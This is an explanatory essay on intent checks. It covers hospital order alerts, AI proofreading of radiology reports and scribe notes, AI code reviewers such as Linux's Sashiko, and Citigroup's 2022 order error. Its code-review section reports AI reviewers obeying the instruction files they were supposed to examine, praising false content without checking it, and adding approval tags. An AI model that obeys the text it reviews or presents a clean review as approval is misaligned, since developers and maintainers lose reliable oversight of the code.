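Indication alerts are closer to a true intent check than a request to confirm the patient's name, since there is some reason to suspect an error. But they prevented only one wrong-patient error for every 4,000 alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Indication-based prescribing prevents wrong-patient medication errors in computerized provider order entry (CPOE)*, a US health agency's summary of a 2013 study by Galanter and colleagues. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* (Galanter, Bryson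 and colleagues, 2014) reports a better rate for confusion between similar drug names, with 176 errors intercepted in 127,458 orders that triggered alerts, or about one in 700.

Clinicians often fail to keep the list of diagnoses up to date, so when a drug fits no listed diagnosis, it is usually because nobody wrote the diagnosis down. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) describes a later test in two American health systems, using alerts for 225 drugs. Clinicians added a diagnosis for about 20 percent of the relevant orders before the alerts and 65 percent afterward, and reviewers judged roughly nine in ten of the additions accurate. Most of these alerts were false alarms about slips, but they improved the records.

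Their effect on slips is less clear. The rate at which clinicians signed an order, withdrew it and re-entered it for another patient did not change significantly. But the rate at which they abandoned an order before signing it and then started one for a different patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. The rate of abandoning an order and then starting one for a different drug rose from 280 to 373. Lambert had expected these increases, because an alert that appears before the signature gives the clinician a chance to notice the slip. Even if every extra abandoned order was a caught slip, clinicians caught only about one slip per 470 alerts. The study also compared periods before and after the alerts were introduced, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the New York hospitals partway through.

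### Proofreading tests with inserted errors

A radiology report gives a checker much more to compare, and language models made it possible to compare free text without a rule for every phrase. In the early tests, researchers usually inserted the errors themselves. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* describes a 2024 study at a hospital in Cologne. Gertz and colleagues took 200 reports and inserted 150 errors into half of them, including omissions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. GPT-4 found 124, or 83 percent. Two senior radiologists averaged 89 percent, and the less experienced doctors averaged 80 percent.

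Inserting errors gives researchers a complete answer key, which real reports lack. It also lets them decide how common the errors are and what they look like. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write the errors and two doctors check a sample. The doctors agreed that GPT-4 had produced the intended error in 95 percent of the left-right errors, but in only 63 percent of the negations, such as "no evidence of emphysema" after a finding of emphysema. A model trained on such data therefore learns partly from mislabeled errors.

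Sun and colleagues also ran two models on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports from a New York hospital. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 reports, or about 1 percent. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. According to RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did so in 163. Precision was therefore about 50 percent if both must agree, or 82 percent if one is enough. Nobody read the reports the models passed, so recall on the real reports is unknown. The reports were also old, so no radiologist received a flag while writing them.

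### Left and right in 10,000 real reports

The left-right study by Weng and colleagues shows how much the choice of test matters. A radiologist read 10,000 real X-ray reports from the three Taiwanese hospital branches and found left-right errors in 120 of them (1.20 percent). The rate was 0.57 percent for reports covering a single requested X-ray and 1.47 percent for those covering several, as after an accident, when one block of text may cover the knee, leg and pelvis.

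The researchers developed their rules on reports from two branches and tested them on 1,804 reports from the third, 18 of which contained an error. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Method | Errors caught, out of 18 | False alarms, out of 1,786 correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10 | 2 |
| Fixed rules plus exceptions for unusual writing styles | 14 | 2 |
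| GPT-4o extracts body parts and sides, then fixed rules decide | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o decides alone | 16 | 57 |

The plain rules caught 10 of the 18 errors in the test. Adding exceptions for unusual phrasing, such as a side written after the body part, raised that to 14, and having GPT-4o standardize the wording beforehand raised it to 16. GPT-4o on its own also caught 16 but raised 57 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its flags were right. With so few errors, the difference between 14 and 16 could easily be luck, but the difference between 7 and 57 false alarms is much harder to explain that way.

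Most of the additional false alarms from the combined method came from reports in which the radiologist had mentioned the other side on purpose, to compare the injured limb with the healthy one. The rules could not distinguish these comparisons from errors. On their own, the rules had avoided these false alarms by accident, because their dictionary lacked the plural forms of some words. When GPT-4o turned the plurals into singulars, the rules recognized the words and flagged the reports.

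Weng and colleagues also ran the usual kind of artificial test, in which they reversed one "left" or "right" in each of 889 correct reports and mixed the altered reports with the originals. On this test, 98 percent of GPT-4o's flags were right, compared with 22 percent on the real reports, so a buyer who saw only the artificial result would have greatly overestimated the tool's precision. Precision was lower on the real reports mainly because only 1 percent of them contained an error, compared with half of the artificial ones. By the published figures, the model wrongly flagged about 2 percent of correct reports in the artificial test and 3 percent in the real one.

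### Notes that an AI scribe drafts

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews and signs. The scribe is a producer, so the errors in the draft are its own. A checker must still determine whether the note matches what the clinician meant, but it has more evidence than usual because the clinician said most of what they meant aloud.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (August 2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Fifty-seven were recordings of British primary care doctors with actors as patients, 45 were American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribe A wrote two styles of note, so there were 565 notes in all.

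An AI model searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each targeted a particular kind of failure, and one looked for anything else. The model flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then checked each of those against the transcript and the full note, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived were spread across 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of the total. Some searches found the same error, so there were roughly 265 distinct errors.

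Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 candidates in their samples that the models had rejected to be real errors. Either the models were too strict or clinicians tend to accept whatever a reviewer shows them, and these samples can't show which.

The largest group of failures concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In another, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, so a later doctor might have withheld aspirin during a heart attack. Scribes B and C also recorded the history from some telephone consultations as physical examination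 findings. On one call, the doctor said they could not examine the patient as they normally would, but the note included an examination section describing the rash.

The most instructive failure for an intent check is a note that recorded "Thumb spica applied". The doctor had proposed a thumb spica, a kind of splint, but immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm." A checker that looked only for support in the transcript could accept the note because the words "thumb spica" appear there. It has to recognize that the doctor withdrew them, much as a cancelled drug order shows that the first order was not the intended one. All 11 findings of this kind came from one consultation, in notes by two of the scribes, so they show that the failure can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

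The share of notes with a failure drops from 31.3 to 24.8 percent when invented identities and dates are excluded. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name, sex and date. One note named a patient "Gemzar", after a chemotherapy drug, because the real name was inaudible. The study had no notes written by doctors for comparison, and it did not measure how many errors a doctor would have caught before signing. It also does not rank the products fairly, since Scribe A received a written transcript while B and C worked from audio.

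### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

The strictness of the review matters even more than these limits. Fox and colleagues had one of the reviewing models rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, with the same evidence and settings but new instructions. The model now had to apply the standard of an informal review before signing, and to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

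The model upheld 9.3 percent of the candidate errors under the strict instructions and 79.0 percent under the lenient ones. Every candidate that changed moved from rejected to upheld. As a result, the share of notes counted as having at least one error rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent, even though the notes came from the same scribes.

The results also depended on the model. Under the strict instructions, the other company's model upheld 17.8 percent of the candidates and found an error in 54.8 percent of the notes. Using both models with a tiebreak added only one percentage point to the share the harsher model upheld alone, so a panel of reviewers can look more rigorous than a single reviewer while barely changing the total.

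Fox and colleagues do not regard either standard as the true one, which seems right. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how much an error matters rather than whether it is real. The strict panel upheld 4 percent of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88 percent. Misplaced text is worth fixing, but a reviewer who has to look for grounds to reject a complaint will usually find some. A hospital that asks a vendor for an error rate therefore also needs the instructions the vendor's reviewers followed. The same applies to the published audits of scribes, in which omissions make up 54 to 86 percent of errors. In this census they made up 23 percent, partly because the panel rejected most of the omissions it reviewed.

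### Why missing content is harder to catch

Automatic checkers have trouble with omissions whatever the standard. For a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they knew exactly what was missing. They took notes that agreed with their transcripts and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering one fact. The main test had 293 copies with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. A language model then read the transcript and a note and judged the note's quality. They ran eight versions of this step, which differed in what they asked the model, how it answered and how many times it tried.

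The first measure was how often the model rated the flawed copy below the clean one, with 50 percent expected from guessing. The eight versions scored 79 to 94 percent when content had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent when it had been omitted. In a real clinic, the model would have no clean copy for comparison. Without one, the best of the versions that gave a score flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the clean ones, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random.

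The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the model to check. The model can compare an invented allergy in a note with the transcript, but to catch a missing one, it must first identify the allergy and then check whether the note includes it. The question "is anything missing?" doesn't specify what to look for. Earlier research on language models found the same weakness outside medicine and traced it to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in its input to each other, because a gap has no words to relate.

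Not all reviewers seem to have this weakness. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

If the explanation is correct, rewording the question should help little, and giving the model a specific fact to look for in the note should help more. Fox and colleagues found both. Asking the model explicitly to consider completeness, taking eight answers instead of one, and having another program rewrite the instructions all failed to produce a usable detector. It helped much more to have the model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and then check whether the note contained each one, such as the clindamycin allergy.

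The way the answers are combined also affects how many omissions the checker catches. A typical transcript produced about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changes an average score. Clean notes averaged 95 percent coverage, against 93 percent for notes with an omission. The researchers instead had a model grade each fact's importance beforehand, and flagged a note whenever a critical fact was missing. This caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the clean ones. A version that takes less compute, in which the model lists and checks the facts in a single long answer, caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. However, it gives only a score, so the clinician has to find the missing fact, which the first version names.

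One objection is that the method resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both begin with a list of facts from the transcript. They reply that a separately written checker, which also went through the facts one by one, did about as well at ranking the flawed notes below the clean ones. A physician also reviewed 10 notes on which the fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the fact-by-fact method on all 10. The physician co-wrote the paper, so this evidence is helpful but not independent. The same physician regraded 10 of the facts behind the flags and rated them less serious than the model had, calling only one critical at first and six after considering more of the context.

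The results also call for caution because the poor performance of ordinary judges comes mainly from one family of models. A model from Google showed the same gap between additions and omissions, but one version of it caught about 20 percent of the omissions with few false alarms. The settings also did not carry over to real notes from the three scribes. The cheaper method flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, which would include 44 percent of the real notes in which the census had found no error. A clinic would have to adjust the threshold on its own notes before using the method.

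Both methods also fail when a fact missing from one section appears elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding that is left out of the examination section but mentioned in the conclusion. The fact-by-fact rule caught none of these cases, and the single long answer caught 4 of 57. Whether they are errors depends on how people read notes, because a doctor who reads the whole note will find the fact but one who goes straight to the examination section will not.

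### Which slips leave a trace

The census roughly ranks errors by how easily a reviewer can prove them from the record. Its strict panel upheld 32 percent of the suspected wrong doses or measurements, 25 percent of the suspected inventions and 21 percent of the statements suspected of being attributed to the wrong person. It upheld only 6 percent of the suspected omissions and 4.5 percent of the suspected cases in which a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite, such as an electrocardiogram that the clinic had yet to arrange. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a note should have included a fact or how firmly the doctor had decided something. The differences between categories were much smaller under the lenient instructions, so the ranking reflects how easy the errors are to prove rather than how common they are.

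A slip is easiest to catch when it contradicts a second, specific statement by the same person or by whoever requested the work. A report that names the wrong side contradicts the X-ray request, and a halved dose contradicts what the doctor told the patient. If the second statement is unreliable, as with an outdated list of diagnoses, a checker can still catch slips but will mostly find gaps in the list. A checker can also catch an omission if the missing fact exists in another source and the checker lists the facts in that source.

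A plausible order in the wrong chart is harder to catch, because the best evidence of the slip is the corrected order, which comes too late for a warning. Adelman's stricter check avoided this problem by making the clinician supply evidence beforehand, and other systems could do the same by asking for a side, a diagnosis or a patient's initials. This takes clinicians' time, and nearly all of the typing only confirms that they had the right chart open, since 58 in every 100,000 orders are for the wrong patient.

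## Code review: does the change do what its author intended?

Programmers often leave better evidence of intent than clinicians do, because they have to explain their work in writing. Most projects use code review, in which a developer submits a change to a program with a description of its purpose, and another developer reads both before accepting the change. The reviewer sees a diff, which is a list of the lines added and removed. Developers submit the diff and description as a pull request on the website GitHub, or email them as a patch in the Linux project.

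Only part of code review checks intent. A reviewer looks for slips by asking whether the code does what the description says, and for mistakes by asking whether the change is a good idea. Ordinary bugs are closer to slips, since no developer means a program to crash, even if the description never mentions crashing. AI reviewers look for all three, and their makers' figures don't separate them.

### What a reviewer can compare a change with

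Suppose a developer at an online shop submits a change with the description "Make shipping free for orders of $50 or more". The new line of code is `if total > 50: shipping = 0`. An order of exactly $50 ships free according to the description but not according to the code. The developer may have typed `>` instead of `>=`, a common slip, or the code may be right and the description loose.

The diff can't settle this, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere. In this invented case, the other evidence is mixed.

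| Evidence | What it contains | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket, which is the request that started the work | "Free shipping over $50" | The code |
| The tests, which run the code on sample cases | A $40 order pays for shipping and a $60 order doesn't | Neither |
| The project's rules | "Test every price limit at the exact limit" | Neither, but a test is missing |
| The surrounding code | The checkout page displays "Free shipping from $50" | The description |

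Here the checker would do best to ask whether the developer meant what the description says or what the code does. Always trusting the code would leave it nothing to flag, and always trusting the description would lead it to recommend `>=`, which would put a bug into working code if the ticket is right. The description, code and tests can also match and still be wrong, because a developer who misread the ticket may repeat the mistake in all three, much as a radiologist may write the wrong side in both sections of a report.

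Descriptions also contain claims about the program. If this description falsely added "no order can come to exactly $50", a reviewer that believed it would drop a correct flag.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) lists the code author's intent among the reasons that code review is hard to automate fully. Researchers call the problem in the example "message-code inconsistency", and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a study of it in pull requests written by AI agents.

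### Bugs that human reviewers missed

The largest public trial of an AI reviewer is in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers email patches to public lists, and the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide what to accept. On March 17, 2026, the Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, which reviews every patch sent to the main list and several others. It uses one of Google's Gemini models to examine each patch in several stages, which range from overall design to security and memory handling, according to its project page. It also uses written guidance for each part of the kernel, based on work by the developer Chris Mason. This guidance includes project rules that a reader could not work out from the code.

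Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, reports a test of Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. When kernel developers fix a bug, they add a "Fixes:" tag that names the change that introduced it, so a tester can run Sashiko on that change and see whether it finds the bug. Sashiko found 53 percent of the bugs, up from a little over 30 percent a couple of months earlier. Gushchin adds that some of the bugs, such as performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code, so finding all of them may not be possible.

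These bugs are the right ones for testing a second check because the existing process missed all of them. The result doesn't show that Sashiko reviews better than people, because any bug a human reviewer caught never entered the kernel and could not be in the sample. Every change in the sample contained a bug, so the test also can't measure how often Sashiko flags good code.

Gushchin writes that false alarms are much harder to measure. From reading the reviews, he judged Sashiko "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes too focused on trivial problems. He asked for a set of faultless changes to test it on. Stoakes (2026), a memory-management maintainer replying in the same thread, doubted that the kernel had any and said his own were "certainly not" faultless. He found Sashiko noisier than Claude with Mason's guidance, but planned to fix bugs Sashiko had reported in his own work.

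### Must an author answer every flag?

Two days after the announcement, Lorenzo Stoakes posted nine patches that tidied up a function for handling large blocks of memory. The discussion turned into a dispute over Sashiko. *The role of LLMs in patch review*, from the Linux news site LWN, covers the dispute, and the emails are in the patch thread, Stoakes's *mm/huge_memory* (2026).

Andrew Morton, who runs memory management, had been accepting patches, and half a day later Sashiko would report possible bugs in them. He decided to wait for its reviews and not to accept a patch series "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted". He would also hold back any series that Sashiko had failed to apply to its copy of the kernel. Under Morton's rule, Sashiko's comments would no longer be advisory and would block a series until its author convinced him to accept it.

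"Andrew, for crying out loud," Stoakes replied. "Please don't do this." He had just spent a 13-hour day revising three series, and Sashiko had failed to apply two of them, although they applied to Morton's own version of the code. In his experience, about half of its comments were valid, but the rest still took time to refute. Some were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered. Sashiko tended to produce new comments each time it ran, so an author might never finish answering them. Stoakes worried that a newcomer would repeatedly revise a series to satisfy false comments until a maintainer told them to stop.

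Another developer, Pedro Falcato, objected that Morton did not require the subsystem's human experts to review a patch. Stoakes supported this objection with a count of 1,358 memory-management patches from recent kernel versions. The project had accepted 229 of them, or 17 percent, even though no maintainer under Morton had written or approved them.

Morton answered that the first rule is not to add bugs, and that Sashiko finds bugs. He thought it a good trade if checking its reports meant accepting less code with fewer errors. Gushchin thought it unreasonable to demand that authors answer every comment from a language model, partly because the comments change from run to run, but reasonable to ask them to deal with the severe ones. Stoakes also suggested concentrating on severe bugs, but wanted the maintainers under Morton to decide which reports deserved attention.

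Morton also asked whether Sashiko would drop a flag if the author explained in the next version's description that the flagged choice was deliberate. Gushchin said he planned to give Sashiko the earlier versions and the whole discussion. This should make it better at checking intent, because an author could explain a deliberate choice once instead of every time. But it would also make Sashiko more likely to drop a flag because of the description, even when the author's explanation is wrong, like the claim that no order comes to exactly $50.

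### Counting by review or by comment

Morton supported his rule with a count of emails in which he had pointed authors to Sashiko's reviews. In 22 cases the author replied that the patches needed changes, and in two that they did not. One reply was unclear, a few called for changes to other code, and 10 to 15 emails had no answer yet. "That's a really high hit rate!" he wrote. Stoakes recalculated the rate as 22 out of 35, or 63 percent, counting 10 unanswered emails as failures. He also pointed out that this was the share of reviews with at least one correct comment, whereas only about half of the individual comments were valid.

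Both men could be right about the same tool. Suppose each comment has a 50 percent chance of being valid, independently of the others. A review with three comments then has an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of containing at least one valid comment. The count by review is useful for judging whether a review is worth opening, but under Morton's rule the author has to answer every comment, so the count by comment better measures the burden. Both figures are uncertain because Morton counted only reviews he had raised himself and Stoakes was estimating from experience.

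Two months later, other maintainers disagreed much more sharply. In *Stop false review statements* (2026), Krzysztof Kozlowski put Sashiko's false alarms at roughly 80 to 90 percent. Guenter Roeck replied that 80 to 90 percent of the comments he had seen were correct, and that he trusted them "significantly more than human reviews". They may have been reading reviews of different kinds of code, or counting different things as false. In *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), the LWN commenter pbonzini notes that human reviewers also produce false positives, but "we just call them questions". Flagging code to ask which of two things the author meant can be useful even when the code turns out to be right.

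Some review comments are correct but unrelated to the author's change. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, sorted 466 findings from the memory-management list by searching for telltale phrases. About 72 percent concerned the patch itself, 12 percent its interaction with existing code, and 9 percent bugs that predated the patch. The rest fit no category. The older bugs were concentrated in 19 percent of the reviews, where they took up more than a quarter of the text on average. The analysis did not test whether the findings were correct.

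A review comment about an older bug is irrelevant to whether the change does what its author intended, and it gives the author a problem somebody else caused. Such comments can still be useful. In the thread *userfaultfd/pagemap* (2026), a developer submitted six fixes for older bugs that Sashiko had flagged while reviewing his new feature.

### When a clean review becomes an approval

Kozlowski's main complaint was that Sashiko had begun adding a "Reviewed-by" tag when it had no objection to a patch. The kernel's rules describe this tag as a reviewer's statement of opinion that a patch is sound, and Kozlowski argued that only a person can make such a statement. Roeck found no rule against Sashiko adding the tag and wanted an official policy. Another maintainer, Laurent Pinchart, called tags from a model misleading and said he would not treat them as a sign that a patch was ready.

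I think Kozlowski and Pinchart have the better argument, even if Roeck is right about the quality of the comments. If a tool finds half of the bugs people miss, its flags are useful, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a patch is sound. A tag makes that evidence look stronger, especially to someone deciding whether to read the patch.

The Linux kernel project has continued to use AI. In July, after further argument over the AI review system Sashiko, the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, said that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by August the maintainer Jakub Kicinski was running several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. Demand for review is also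 growing. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, so AI that writes code faster doesn't speed them up by itself.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the meaning of a changed line

OpenAI's AI reviewer checks every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that authors change their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. By October 2025, the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It draws on earlier research such as CriticGPT (2024), a model OpenAI built for simpler tasks and did not consider practical to deploy.

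Most earlier reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines. OpenAI's reviewer can search all of the project's files and run the code. In OpenAI's tests, this helped a GPT-5 model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. The shop example suggests why access to all the files would help a reviewer both catch problems and avoid false alarms. The message on the checkout page is strong evidence of what the shop promised, but it isn't in the diff.

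Trębacz and colleagues attribute many false alarms to misread intentions. An automatic check used while training a model can have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the developer wanted. A reviewer in everyday use must work from incomplete specifications and changing conventions, and the researchers want it to avoid "over-asserting intent". They gave up some recall to reduce false alarms because they reasoned that developers will bypass a noisy tool. Projects can adjust this balance with their own written guidelines.

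The 52.7 percent figure shows that developers take the comments seriously, but it doesn't measure precision. A developer may make a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing, or may follow a wrong comment, as when the shop's developer changes a correct `>` to `>=`. LWN reader iabervon (2026) applies this point to Sashiko in *False positive identification rate*. If a reviewer catches half of the bugs but its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many, the code gets worse. The figure can also understate precision, because a developer short of time may ignore a correct comment.

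Morton's count is a little stronger in this respect, since the patch authors said in writing that their patches needed changes. Tracking how many accepted changes later needed repair would be better still. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer such repairs since OpenAI introduced the reviewer, but give no figure. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### What independent benchmarks measure

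Benchmarks avoid this problem by starting with a known bug. Pereira and colleagues built theirs from SWE-Bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. They traced each bug back to the pull request that introduced it and kept the 584 cases in which a reviewer could have detected the bug. The AI reviewer gets the pull request and the full repository, and three language models judge whether its comments identify the bug. The strongest system found only about a third of the bugs, and Google's commercial product Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent.

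Like Gushchin's test, this one uses bugs that got past human review. His figure is higher even though he did not remove bugs that would be hard to see in the code. The guidance written for each part of the kernel may explain some of the difference. But he was testing his own tool, and the projects and models were different, so the figures can't be used to rank the tools.

The evidence for precision is much weaker. The first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), tested a method in which an AI agent criticizes its own answer and tries again. The agent found more bugs, but a smaller share of its comments were useful, particularly with a small model. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) summarize precision on the benchmark as close to 5 percent at high recall, compared with about 75 percent for BitsAI-CR, a tool used in industry.

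At 5 percent, a developer would read 20 comments to find one bug, and few would keep doing that. But the benchmark has only one known bug for each pull request. If the scoring credits only that bug, a comment about another real problem counts as an error, so the figure is probably too low. Industrial figures are probably too high, because the companies that publish them choose what counts as a good comment. As with the AI scribes, the measured error rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions. I would not use either to predict how many false alarms a particular team will see.

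Yang and colleagues also cite a benchmark called c-CRAB, on which single tools found 20 to 32 percent of the problems and four tools together found 41.5 percent. Different tools evidently miss different problems. A project can combine their flags to catch more errors, or keep only the flags that several tools agree on, which should reduce false alarms but will discard some real errors.

### Rules that no test can check

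AI reviewers do worst on changes to instruction files. These plain-language documents, such as AGENTS.md, tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project, for example which commands to run and which files to leave alone. Ordinary tests can't show whether an instruction is true or necessary, so review is the main protection against bad ones.

Yang and colleagues examined 2,870 pull requests that changed these files in 2,246 popular projects. Nearly 72 percent received no substantive review of the instructions. About 19 percent of AI reviewers' comments concerned spelling, formatting or layout, compared with 3 percent of human reviewers' comments. Human reviewers more often pointed out that something was missing or factually wrong, or asked whether a rule should exist.

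In 139 of the pull requests, an AI had written the instruction file and both a person and an AI had reviewed it. In 109 of these, or 78 percent, the person raised a substantive concern that the AI had missed. This is good evidence that the AI review could not replace the human one. It doesn't show which review was better overall, because a pull request was counted even if the AI missed only one concern, and the figure leaves out anything the AI caught and the person missed.

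The researchers then gave three current AI reviewers the full repositories and checked how many of 1,912 validated human concerns each one raised. OpenCode raised 3.9 percent, Claude Code 3.2 percent and Codex 1.3 percent. Together they covered only 6.9 percent. Some of this is by design, at least for Codex, since OpenAI trains its reviewer to comment only on important problems and nearly a third of its reviews here were very short. The scoring also didn't count valid concerns that people had not raised. Still, the code's authors had acted on 71 percent of the concerns that all three tools missed and whose outcome was known.

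Two of the study's examples show how a reviewer can fail to use evidence of intent. In one project, the author had explicitly decided to focus on Python 3.12 and leave out support for graphics processors for now, but Codex recommended keeping support for Python 3.10 and adding support for graphics processors. In another project, an instruction file mentioned an old directory that did not exist. A human reviewer caught the error, but OpenCode listed the same passage among the file's strengths because it had accepted the file's description of the project without checking it.

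A third example is less convincing. Two reviewers told an author that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, when the file named Java 21. The researchers call this an invention, but Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so the reviewers may have applied later knowledge to an older change.

Yang and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from how these tools start up. A coding agent normally loads a project's instruction file before starting work, and it may do so even when asked to review that same file. In several cases, the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to check. A project could prevent this by having the reviewer load the old version of the file as its instructions and treat the new version only as text to examine.

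## Trades and payments: is this the order the person meant to give?

A trader's order may contain little more than the name of a share index and a number, so a checker has much less to read than in a clinical note or a pull request. Most checks on trades and payments are fixed rules. Citigroup used numerical limits on orders, and the payee-name checks that banks have described use matching rules. An AI model that compares a benefit applicant's documents with what a caseworker typed has so far been tested only in a simulation. When an AI agent shops for someone, a fixed rule can compare the purchase with what the person authorized.

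### The Citigroup error, step by step

On the morning of May 2, 2022, Citigroup's London firm received a request to sell 24,800 lots of futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. A trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling European shares, starting with $58 million worth. Two British regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), later fined the firm about £61.6 million in total. Their notices, including the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), describe what happened almost minute by minute.

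The tool for splitting an index into its shares was down, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system, which had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of index units. At 8:54 the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit cost $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally displayed the basket's value at the previous day's closing price. The field's data feed was down, so the system substituted a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. An empty field would have been safer than this plausible number. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

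At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard stops and the rest soft. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure, only the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and picked the override without scrolling down. The hard stops cancelled 58 of the stock orders. A final confirmation box then gave the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

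| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard stops in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading system after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open to selling when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

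By the time the trader cancelled at 9:10, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4 percent within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The loss could have been far larger, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that cut each order into small pieces to sell over the day. This slow pace gave the trader time to notice the mistake, though it had nothing to do with error checking.

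The monitoring teams did not help. The desk that monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. Within six seconds, the covering desk received 284 alerts about large orders, but it passed none of them on. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the error at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly.

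### What a warning about intent would need to know

A warning that read "This order is about 7,600 times the size you meant" would have been hard to ignore. To produce it, the system would have needed some evidence that the intended size was $58 million, which could have come from three sources.

One is the client's request. The trader was hedging part of a position worth about $1.075 billion, so the hedge should have been smaller than that, but the basket was more than 400 times the size of the whole position. A checker that could link the basket to the request could have flagged the mismatch without knowing the exact amount the trader intended. But at 9:07 the trader was still checking whether the colleague had booked the client's trade, so it may not have been in the system at 8:56.

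The number itself can also indicate what the person meant. An order for $58 million was well below the $100 million at which the system warned about a basket's size, but 58 million index units cost $444 billion, an absurd amount. A simple program with a price for the index could have calculated both values and prompted the person to confirm whether they meant $58 million, without using AI.

The last is what is usual for the stock. The system already compared each order with the stock's average daily trading volume and gave a soft warning if the order was more than 30 percent of it. Those warnings were among the hundreds in the pop-up.

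The final confirmation box suggests that displaying the correct number is not enough. It showed a total nearly 3,400 times the intended one, but no figure to compare it with. A trader clicking through boxes might have dismissed a better warning too, but one question about the size of the whole basket would at least have been easier to read than 711 lines about its parts.

A language model could in principle read the client's message and compare it with the order. There appears to be little public evidence on whether such checks work in trading. Every control the two regulators describe is a fixed limit or a person watching a screen, and their notices give no recall or precision figures. Banks have little reason to publish how often their traders make mistakes, so outsiders mostly learn about order checks when one fails badly enough for a regulator to investigate.

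### Hard and soft stops in practice

Both regulators regard the lack of a hard stop on a basket's total value as the main failure. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London firm added the same limit 11 days after the error. It also lowered the hard limit on a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million.

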